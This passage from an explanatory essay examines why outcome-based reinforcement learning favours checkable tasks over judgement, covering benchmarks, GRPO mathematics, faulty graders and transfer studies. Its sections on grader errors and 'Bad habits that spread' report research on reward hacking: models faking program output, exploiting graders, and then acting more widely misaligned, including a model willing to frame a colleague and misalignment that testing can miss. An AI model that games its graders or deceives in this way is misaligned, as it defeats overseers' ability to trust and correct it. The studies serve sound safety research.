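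In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier attempts. A researcher who can do this well can skip many experiments. A naive prediction repeats a main score from earlier in the run, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed about half the distance between the naive prediction's accuracy and that limit. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend line, they would close 90 per cent of it by October 2030, but the trend is fitted to a handful of models and could easily be wrong by years.

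*TasteVal* found that models can exceed experts at choosing the next experiment when a reliable score shows how the last one went. This is strong evidence that research judgement is not a single ability that models lack. *TasteVal* leaves out one part of taste, picking the problem, which has no such score.

### Forecasting and persuasion

An AI system has won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a forecasting website where people and AI systems predict the same events. Forecasting seems to require judgement. To estimate whether a government will fall by June, for example, a forecaster has to weigh rumours, precedents and the characters of a few politicians, with no formula for combining them. Luck plays a part in any one tournament, but a system without skill is very unlikely to win.

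*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A good canvasser has to notice what a stranger cares about and decide when to press and when to stop, which most people would call judgement.

Both activities have measurable outcomes, such as whether the government falls by June or whether the donor gives £20. This suggests that how well models do a task is more closely related to whether its outcome can be measured than to its subject. If so, "judgement" is too broad a name for what models lack.

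Measurable outcomes cover only part of either job. A tournament needs questions that someone can settle by a fixed date, so it can include whether a ceasefire will last until March but not whether the ceasefire was a mistake. Entrants are also given the questions, so winning doesn't show that they could do what an adviser to a foreign ministry must do, which is notice which question the minister should be asking.

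The donation figures have a similar limit. If a pensioner mentions that she has fallen behind on her heating bill, one canvasser might talk her into giving £50, while another might thank her and move on. The first does better by the study's measure, but the second may have shown better judgement. An AI system that raises three times as much money is a better fundraiser, but it could be a better or a worse judge of whom to ask.

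### What the tests leave out

Wei pointed out that hard-to-grade tasks rarely make popular benchmarks. Experts could grade each answer by hand, but they would have to repeat this for every new model. The problem is worst for long projects. Fixing a single fault takes an hour and has a clear end, whereas a six-month research project involves vague goals and changes of plan. The long tasks that a program can grade are therefore an unusual sample of long tasks.

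A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let a be a model's success rate on checkable tasks and b its rate on hard-to-grade ones. If checkable tasks make up a share p of some job and a share q of a test suite, the suite overstates the model's success at the job by

(q − p)(a − b)

Suppose a model succeeds at 90 per cent of checkable tasks and 30 per cent of tasks that need judgement, and that checkable tasks make up half the job but 95 per cent of the test suite. The model would succeed at 60 per cent of the job but score 87 per cent on the suite, 27 points too high. Improvements in judgement would also have little effect on the score. If the model's success rate on judgement tasks rose from 30 to 50 per cent, its success rate on the job would rise by 10 points but its score by only 1.

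A single overall score can hide a large gap or the fact that the gap is closing, and readers cannot tell from the score which is happening.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A rise in such measures is good evidence of improvement on the tasks they contain, but weaker evidence of improvement on tasks that nobody has found a way to include.

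METR made a more dramatic estimate in November 2026, after Anthropic let it study internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities "on well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

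The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where somebody has already decided what to do and what would count as success. It doesn't cover choosing a research direction, noticing that a project has the wrong goal, or deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It also doesn't mean that Anthropic does all its research twice as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR pointed out that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make the speed-up look larger. It also warned of the opposite error, since automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

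In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes two weeks' work in a morning may then wait a week for someone to decide what she should do next.

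Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show others how to develop AI faster.

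Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation from the assessment, AI systems might be less than a year from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and he sees no clear bottleneck. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data over the next 12 months and found no significant ones, although it was not confident about this. But choosing what to work on could also become a bottleneck, and an index of well-specified tasks would not reveal this in advance. The extrapolation therefore assumes either that models will learn to make such choices about as quickly as they improve on well-specified tasks, or that the choices matter less than researchers think. METR's figures are not evidence for either assumption, though either could be true.

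Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks have already misled people. He says automatically graded tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks than the charts imply. By OpenAI's own numbers, its agents completed just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Several months earlier, Mythos Preview had completed half of METR's tasks at lengths of 16 hours or more. If these figures are taken at face value, agents reached about the same success rate on benchmark tasks that were at least four times as long.

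The comparison is suggestive, but it involves different models, different work and different ways of estimating how long a person would take. Real tasks are also harder for reasons that have little to do with judgement. An agent may not have access to a system it needs, or may not know about a decision the team made over lunch. As agents improve, employees probably give them harder jobs, which would hold down the success rate. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

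Some of the apparent gap could also come from the tests of judgement. Studies that depend on human graders are slow, so the models they test are often out of date by publication, and a model can move from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. The tests may also compare models and experts on unequal budgets. If *TasteVal* had given its best model a budget equal to the cost of an expert, the model might have done even better, and the same could be true of agents that write research papers.

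Better tests of judgement will need more work from people. METR's November update includes longer and more open-ended tasks than its original suite, and its own researchers had to score the test designs. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the two rejected papers, welcomed the change and said much more work was needed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. To plot such a trend, METR would need many graded attempts from each generation of models, and graders who apply the same standard to every attempt.

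## Why training on outcomes favours checkable tasks

These measurements don't show what causes the gap, but Wei suggests a cause in his explanation of verifier's law. He says a neural network learns most when its developers can make many updates and each update carries a lot of information. Checkable tasks meet both conditions.

### Learning by comparison

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to raise the expected reward:

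R(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

The quality of an answer enters this formula only through r. If r scores a bad answer above a good one, a model that maximises R will favour the bad answer.

The training program cannot average over every possible answer, so it uses a sample to estimate which way to move the parameters:

∇R(θ) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

The last factor is the direction in which answer y becomes more likely fastest, and the reward determines how far to go in that direction. GRPO replaces the raw reward with the answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

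A_i = (r_i − average) / standard deviation

In the earlier example of eight attempts with three right answers, each right answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77. If only one had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so training responds more strongly to a rare success than to a common one. *OR Else* (2026) traces this method to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from 2024, and notes that the better-known DeepSeek-R1 later used it on a larger scale.

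### Groups with nothing to compare

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, GRPO can learn only from problems where some answers pass and others fail. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n answers contains both kinds with probability

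1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a group of 16, this is nearly 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.15 when p is 0.01, and about 0.016 when p is 0.001. At that last rate, the program has to generate about a thousand answers to get one group it can learn from. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) explains that even then the update is very noisy, because it usually depends on a single success. Training will reinforce that success even if it was a lucky guess.

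Problems that the model almost always solves are as unhelpful as those it almost never solves. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealised model of GRPO in which the speed of improvement is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. Improvement is fastest when p is 0.5, is about 127 times slower when p is 0.01 or 0.99, and never starts when p is 0.

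Long tasks can easily fall into this last region. The LessWrong post *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* quotes the example of a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete it 82 per cent of the time. If the weaker model is rewarded only for completing the whole task, it will almost never have a first success to learn from. It could practise the steps separately if something could grade them.

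These calculations concern difficulty more than checkability. A model with no chance of proving a conjecture learns nothing from trying, however good the proof checker is. But when a program can grade the answers, developers can usually adjust the difficulty. For an experiment on faulty graders, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) generated 50,000 arithmetic problems and set their difficulty so that two small models initially got about 20 per cent right. To do the same with policy decisions, developers would need a way to tell which ones the model got right.

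A reward model rarely produces ties because it gives almost every answer a slightly different score, but a higher score may not mean the answer is better.

### What a noisy grader costs

Suppose a grader accepts good answers at rate t and bad ones at rate f, and that its mistakes are otherwise random. On average, a good answer then earns t and a bad one earns f. If r* is the reward that a perfect grader would give, the average reward is

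E[r | r*] = f + (t − f) · r*

Cai, Wang and colleagues derive this relation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Subtracting the group's average removes the constant f, so the learning signal shrinks to t − f times its original size.

Take a grader with t = 0.65 and f = 0.35, which marks 65 per cent of answers correctly. The signal is only 0.3 times as strong as with a perfect grader. When p is 0.5, the random variation stays the same, because half the answers pass under either grader. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so to get the same precision the developer needs

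1 / 0.3² ≈ 11

times as many. A group of 16 answers would have to become a group of about 178. The same factor appears in the theory of learning from mislabelled examples, where *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) has the number of examples growing as 1/(1 − 2η)², with η as the share of wrong labels. A developer can probably afford 11 times as many ten-second checks, but she may not be able to afford 11 times as many expert reviews.

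Rad and colleagues arrive at a lower figure, with the number of updates growing as 1/(t − f), which is about 3.3 in this example. They assume that each update averages over so many answers that luck cancels out, so the noise only makes each step shorter. Real training probably falls somewhere between the two figures. If t equals f, the grader provides no information and the model drifts, and if t is below f, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at t = f when they trained a small model on programming problems with deliberately corrupted rewards.

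Models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one, the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, which the formula doesn't predict. When the training budget is fixed, random error can also lower the final score, not just delay learning.

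Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, gained 21 points on a test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points after training with correct ones. This result fits the theory badly, because by the formula random rewards should have produced no gain. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a newer test. One explanation is that it had already seen the older test, since it could complete more than half of the problems from their opening words, but researchers still disagree about this. The disagreement matters for the whole field because, by Gupta and Joshi's count, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

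Language models used as graders tend to be noisier than answer keys, even in mathematics. On one test, a rule-based checker rejected 10 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16 per cent of correct answers and accepted 34 per cent of wrong ones. When p is 0.5, the rule-based checker needs about 1.2 times as many samples as a perfect grader, and the language model needs nearly four times as many. Needing more samples would be tolerable if all the mistakes were random.

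### Errors that training finds

Egashira and colleagues call a grading error random if, once it is settled whether the answer is right, the error doesn't depend on the question or on anything else about the answer. A systematic error does depend on them. For instance, a grader might pass any answer that contains a certain word. The reward is then

r = r* + b(x, y) + ε

where b is the systematic error and ε is random noise that averages to zero. With enough samples ε disappears, but b doesn't, and training maximises r* + b. More samples then only give a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

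For example, suppose a model gets half its answers right and opens 2 per cent of them, right or wrong, with "Certainly". The grader's only mistake is to pass wrong answers that open this way. It therefore accepts all right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones, so t − f is 0.98. But answers that open with "Certainly" always pass, while the others pass half the time, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer opens with it, f has risen to 1, t − f has fallen to 0, and the model can learn nothing more from the grader.

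Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment with their arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate grader, the model reached 86 per cent accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the grader also passed any answer that contained "Certainly", the model could use the word and still do careful arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 per cent. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent because, instead of doing careful arithmetic, the model learned to write something that looked like a computer program and make up the output.

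The grader's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. One version of the grader passed wrong answers that were close to the right one, and the model's performance levelled off. Another version passed only the close answers on one side of the right one. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, probably because its errors pushed the model consistently in one direction.

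Some systematic errors are much less harmful. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which weak software tests inflated a model's reward during training without changing its accuracy on new problems. More training makes things worse mainly when the grader passes a kind of bad answer that the model can learn to produce.

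Cai and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, although less clear-cut. In one, the grader wrongly passed 20 per cent of bad answers, and wrongly failed 5 per cent of good answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. On these figures t − f was never below 0.35, so random errors should only have slowed the model's learning. Instead, its average score on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3 per cent before training to 17.6 per cent afterwards. The experiment did not include a run with equally frequent random errors, so it is hard to say how much of the fall occurred because the errors depended on format.

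They also trained four models with a real language model as the grader. All four did worse on average than when a rule-based checker graded them, and one scored 8.7 per cent instead of 12.6, which was below its score before training. Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case, in which the grader tended to accept answers with a certain kind of opening. By the end of training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

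Developers can repair some of this damage. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with formats, correcting the updates for the grader's error rates raised the score to more than 31 per cent. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate grader at every tenth step largely prevented the levelling-off, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. These remedies need trustworthy grades. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), for example, estimates the error rates from a small calibration set. Developers can work out the right answers to a few hundred sums much more easily than they can assemble a few hundred policy decisions that everyone agrees were wise.

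Most of these experiments use small models and mathematics problems, because the experimenters need to know the right answers to see what the grader got wrong. Nobody can run quite the same experiment on open-ended judgement, where the grader's errors are probably worse. The best-known examples of such errors come from over-optimised reward models.

### Waiting for results

Egashira and colleagues trained their models for 500 rounds, which raised the models' scores from about 20 to 90 per cent under an accurate grader. If each round has to wait for the results of the one before, 500 rounds involve 83 minutes of waiting when a check takes ten seconds, and 500 years when an outcome takes a year.

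Real training is slower than the first figure suggests, because the program also has to generate the answers and update the parameters. But training on slow outcomes requires these steps too. Wei thinks progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital iteration is faster.

Running trials side by side doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. A million one-year trials would all test the same model, which could not improve its choices until the year was over. Training on old records avoids the wait, as with forecasting questions whose answers are already known. But if the model recommends a different policy from the one people chose, the record contains no outcome with which to score that recommendation.

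### Which decision made the difference

Even a quick and accurate result may not show what the model did right. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on this problem, calls that a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. Hard competition problems take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Agents often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over ten to more than a hundred turns. If an agent fails because of one mistake at turn 3, training penalises the mistake and all the good work after it equally.

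Pretraining doesn't have this difficulty, because it compares every predicted token with the one that came next. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model gains about 3 bits of information from each token for most of pretraining. A pass or fail carries at most 1 bit, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that it may come only after hundreds of thousands of tokens. The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, since many of the bits in pretraining concern wording, while the single bit concerns whether the answer was good. Even so, one bit provides little information about an answer that took a hundred decisions.

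With enough attempts, the effects of the other decisions average out, but that can take thousands of attempts. Suppose that talking to customers early raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 52 per cent. For that difference to be twice its typical random error, someone would have to compare about 5,000 projects that included these early conversations with 5,000 that didn't. This is feasible for a task that runs on a computer in a few minutes, but hardly for a six-month research project.

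Researchers have tried to assign credit to individual steps. *TRCA* (2026) scores each step against a rubric, so the model can learn even when no attempt succeeds. But whoever writes the rubric has to know what a good step looks like. This may be easy for a software repair, where finding the faulty file is a good step. It is much harder for the first month of a research project, when a strange result could be a discovery or a waste of time.

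Another method is to go back to turn 3, try a different action and see whether the outcome changes. Zhang shows that this measures the effect of the action, given a particular way of continuing, provided everything else returns to its earlier state. A programmer can reset a software environment, but nobody can do this with a merger or a prison sentence.

Records alone may not even show whether a decision helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which can be restated in terms of a doctor who gives a drug to some of her patients, for reasons she doesn't record. Every patient recovers. The treated patients might have died without the drug, or they might have recovered anyway and the drug would have killed the untreated patients. The doctor's records would look the same in both cases, however many patients she had.

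### The structural argument

These points fit together into an argument that training on outcomes produces the gap, whatever the details of a particular model.

1. Outcome-based training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns more reward than its other attempts. The mathematics supports this, because it describes what the update does.
2. A model improves fastest when it succeeds some of the time, the grader separates good answers from bad, results arrive quickly, and each result depends on few decisions. The mathematics supports this too.
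3. If the grader consistently passes some kind of bad answer that the model can learn to produce, more training can make the model worse. The mathematics shows how this could happen, and the experiments show that it does.
4. Open-ended judgement usually meets the conditions in premise 2 less well than checkable tasks do, and its graders more often have the fault in premise 3. The mathematics doesn't support this. Checkable tasks have quick and reliable graders by definition, but only evidence can show how bad the graders of judgement are.
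5. Outcome-based training therefore improves performance on checkable tasks more than it directly improves judgement. This follows from the first four.
6. What a model learns from checkable tasks does not carry over to judgement well enough to make up the difference, and neither does the rest of its training. The mathematics says nothing about this.
7. Outcome-based training therefore leaves models better at checkable tasks than at open-ended judgement. This follows only if premise 6 is true.

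Premise 4 is plausible as a generalisation, but it has exceptions, such as forecasts on old questions and conjectures that a model has no chance of proving. The argument also does not establish how long the gap will last, since people may find better ways to grade judgement.

Premise 6 is the most doubtful. The formulas treat each problem as though the model learned it separately, but the same parameters produce all of its answers. An update that makes a correct proof more likely also slightly changes how the model answers the woman with the forgetful father, and the formulas don't show whether that change makes its advice to her better or worse.

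## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement

Researchers can test premise 6 by training copies of one model on different kinds of task and measuring how well each copy does on the others. Most comparisons of RLVR with RLHF can't show whether the premise is true, because the two methods usually use different prompts as well as different sources of reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately and kept everything else as constant as they could.

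### Maths lessons and chat lessons

The main experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. Each run used the same algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chatbot requests. The reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that never saw the known answers. The open-ended requests had no known answers, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

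The table gives scores on three of the tests. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the trained model answers open-ended requests, and another AI model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
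| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a model on maths with a verifier also made it much better at conversation, so what a model learns from checkable tasks carries over. But training it on conversation improved its AlpacaEval 2 score about twice as much. It also improved the model's maths almost as much as maths training did, even though only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts involved mathematics or statistics.

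One way to compare the two directions is to divide the gain from practising the other kind of task by the gain from practising the kind being tested. For conversation, as AlpacaEval 2 measures it, this is

(29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) ≈ 0.45

and for maths it is

(79.2 − 71.6) / (79.8 − 71.6) ≈ 0.93

The figure for transfer from maths to chat rises to 0.71 on Arena-Hard, so its exact size means little. The figure for transfer from chat to maths falls to 0.61 on AIME, a harder competition where maths practice kept a small advantage. Transfer from chat to maths is still nearly as strong as transfer from maths to chat on this pair of tests, and it is twice as strong on the main pair.

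The benefit of maths practice for conversation also levelled off. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2 after five passes through the maths problems, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after fifteen. Over the same period, the chat run's score rose from 42.4 to 61.2. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3. More checkable practice of this sort does not seem to close the gap.

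The verifier is only partly responsible. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with the reward model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 12.7 points with the web questions but by only 4.4 with the maths problems. If a prompt asks for the probability that a four-digit number is odd, correct answers differ little, so training with a reward model can teach little about tact or clarity.

This result also requires a correction to the structural argument. The reward model scored only the finished response, so the chat run was outcome-based training too. If training on maths leaves a model worse at conversation than training on chat does, the cause is the reliance on checkable tasks rather than the use of outcome-based rewards.

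### What the gains consist of

Some of the improvement in conversation may have little to do with reasoning. The model hit the length limit on about a quarter of the Arena-Hard requests before maths training and on about 3 per cent afterwards. Any training that rewards finished answers would probably reduce these cutoffs.

Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Maths practice with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat practice raised it to 35.1. By the same calculation as before, the transfer from maths to conversation was about 0.17. It also gained only about 3 points on MATH500, so it had less new skill to carry over. Still, the large transfer in Qwen may partly reflect how much a model without instruction training has to learn about answering.

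Chat practice may have improved the model's maths only by drawing out what it had picked up in pretraining, since a related Qwen model improved at maths even when its rewards were random. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because the share of MATH500 problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself detect sound reasoning.

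The study has other limits. The models are small, they answer a single message without reasoning at length first, and other AI models judge the open-ended answers. When Yin and colleagues changed the judge, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for maths training and from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training. The absolute scores therefore depend on the judge, though the order stayed the same, as it did in a repeat with a model twice the size. The chat run also had an advantage, because it was trained against a model of human preferences and then tested on something similar.

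More importantly, a test of conversation doesn't measure wisdom. If the woman with the forgetful father gets two replies, the judge can tell which is clearer and kinder, but not whether calling her brothers that night would have been better for the family. Yin and colleagues show that training with a verifier does less to improve a model's ability to write replies that a judge likes than training with a reward model does. Good judgement might transfer better or worse than that ability.

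### Studies that disagree

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, are more optimistic about maths practice. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths alone, and its average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. About 60 per cent of that gain came from the conversation test, where the model had scored only 10 out of 100 before the maths training. Such a low score suggests that it struggled with the form of the task, which fits the pattern in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

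The training method made a big difference. When Huan and colleagues instead trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to maths problems, its average on those four tests fell to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the kind of solution. They also examined more than 20 existing models that were good at maths. In most, the gains had not carried over to other areas, and the models trained by imitation did worst.

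This helps to explain a less encouraging result from Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025). In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, they compared several maths-trained models with models of similar size that they had trained to think before answering ordinary requests. The maths models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across tests of chat and creative writing. But several of the maths models had learned by imitating a stronger model, and all of them were trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning on maths contributed to the gap. It also doesn't show that maths training made them worse writers than before.

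In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the 48,000 maths problems from Huan and colleagues' project. Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. This may be partly because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

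Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating an answer as two steps, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on maths makes some strategies more common and others rarer, and these preferences can spread to tasks that resemble the training problems. For a new task, let M be the strategies that work, S the strategies that training favours most, and π₀ the model's original probability of choosing a strategy. In the limit of long training, the model picks a strategy that works with probability

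π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

A model asked for advice might list the options 20 per cent of the time, estimate costs 20 per cent of the time and ask a question first the other 60 per cent. If maths training favoured listing and estimating, then at the limit the model would do each half the time and never ask a question first. Its chance of taking a good approach would rise from 20 to 50 per cent when the person needed the options listed, but fall from 60 per cent to zero when the person needed to be asked a question. Real training stops well before this limit, and the theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, but the example shows how the same training could help with some decisions and hurt with others.

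The answers themselves fit this account fairly well. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training it on maths. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the untrained model's 16, but the untrained model might have produced it in a larger sample.

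The evidence is less encouraging on calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train a small Qwen model on factual questions. On other subjects its accuracy barely changed, but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model was right about 54 per cent of the time, so an error of 0.46 is what we would expect if it claimed to be certain of nearly everything. A right-or-wrong reward encourages this because it does not penalise confident guessing.

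Damani and colleagues then asked the model to state its confidence, q, and changed the reward to

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the model earns most on average by reporting q = p, which gives it an expected reward of p². It therefore does best to give its most probable answer and to be honest about its doubts. This cut the calibration error on other subjects to 0.21. Knowing how far to trust one's own opinion is a large part of good judgement, and here a small change to a checkable reward improved it well outside the training questions.

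### Bad habits that spread

Training can carry bad habits as well as skills from one task to another. In an Anthropic study of November 2025, models learned to exploit faulty graders on coding tasks and then became more widely misaligned, meaning that they acted against the intentions of the people they were supposed to serve (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

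Anthropic's explanation is that the models learned during pretraining to associate this kind of cheating with bad conduct in general, so making the cheating more likely also made other bad conduct more likely. This may be why a habit can spread further than a skill. A willingness to deceive can show up in any conversation, including the many where knowing how to factorise a polynomial is of no use.

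Anthropic tried to remove the misalignment with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. The misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Anthropic had more success when it changed the training prompts to present exploiting the grader as acceptable, which reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The likely reason is that the model could then exploit the grader without becoming untrustworthy.

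Dubiński and colleagues warn that such remedies can hide a problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o to imitate a mixture of harmless conversations and code with undisclosed security holes. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the questions were formatted like the coding examples, the rate was 25 per cent. They found a similar weakness after changing the training prompts, although it was smaller when the model learned from its own answers or from worked reasoning, as Anthropic's models did. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions could easily miss the misalignment.

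It is unclear how often models that learn to exploit graders become misaligned more widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their runs produced models that exploited the graders, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One badly affected model was willing to frame a colleague in 65 per cent of trials but misbehaved in at most 5.5 per cent of trials on each of three other tests. Two of the four models had also become more misaligned from training on documents about the exploits, before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its models. Practice with faulty graders can therefore explain only part of the change in those two.

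Models may learn to exploit a grader from very little bad data. In *Countdown-Code*, they learned to do this when only 1 per cent of the solutions they imitated exploited the grader, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. This bears on premise 6, because some of what carries over from checkable tasks could make a model's judgement worse.

### From small models to frontier models

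These experiments show partial transfer from checkable tasks in the models they tested. The results cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in a frontier model, and even its direction can differ between models. Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours each on eight chips, whereas companies train their best models for far longer and on a much wider range of tasks, which might teach more general habits of thought.

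Frontier models also learn from both verifiers and human preferences, so their developers want to know how further training on checkable tasks affects a model that already converses well. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model further maths training with a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. The two tests are supposed to measure much the same thing, so it is hard to say whether the maths training did any harm.

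A better experiment would take two copies of a frontier model, train one on many more checkable tasks, and have experienced people grade both models' decisions without knowing which model made them. None of these studies comes close to that. Until someone runs such an experiment, premise 6 is a reasonable guess about frontier models, with some support from studies of small ones.

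## Turning judgement into a training signal

If developers have a way to score judgement, they can train a model on it directly instead of waiting for it to carry over from mathematics. Researchers tried many ways to score it in 2025 and 2026, and each needs a source for its standard of good judgement.

Suppose the woman with the forgetful father writes again a year later. He has twice left the gas on, but he wants to stay in his own house. She drives over every evening and is worn out. She asks whether she should move him into a care home.

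### What raters prefer

A reward model fitted to people's choices would probably give a high score to a reply that is clear, kind and specific to her situation. This kind of training can greatly improve conversation, as it did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. But the raters see only the reply and never find out how the father settles in, and he is not one of the raters.

A reward model can also learn to reward features that have little to do with good advice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer. Answer length stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

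### Why quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model is trained for a long time against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a language model against each proxy and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score.

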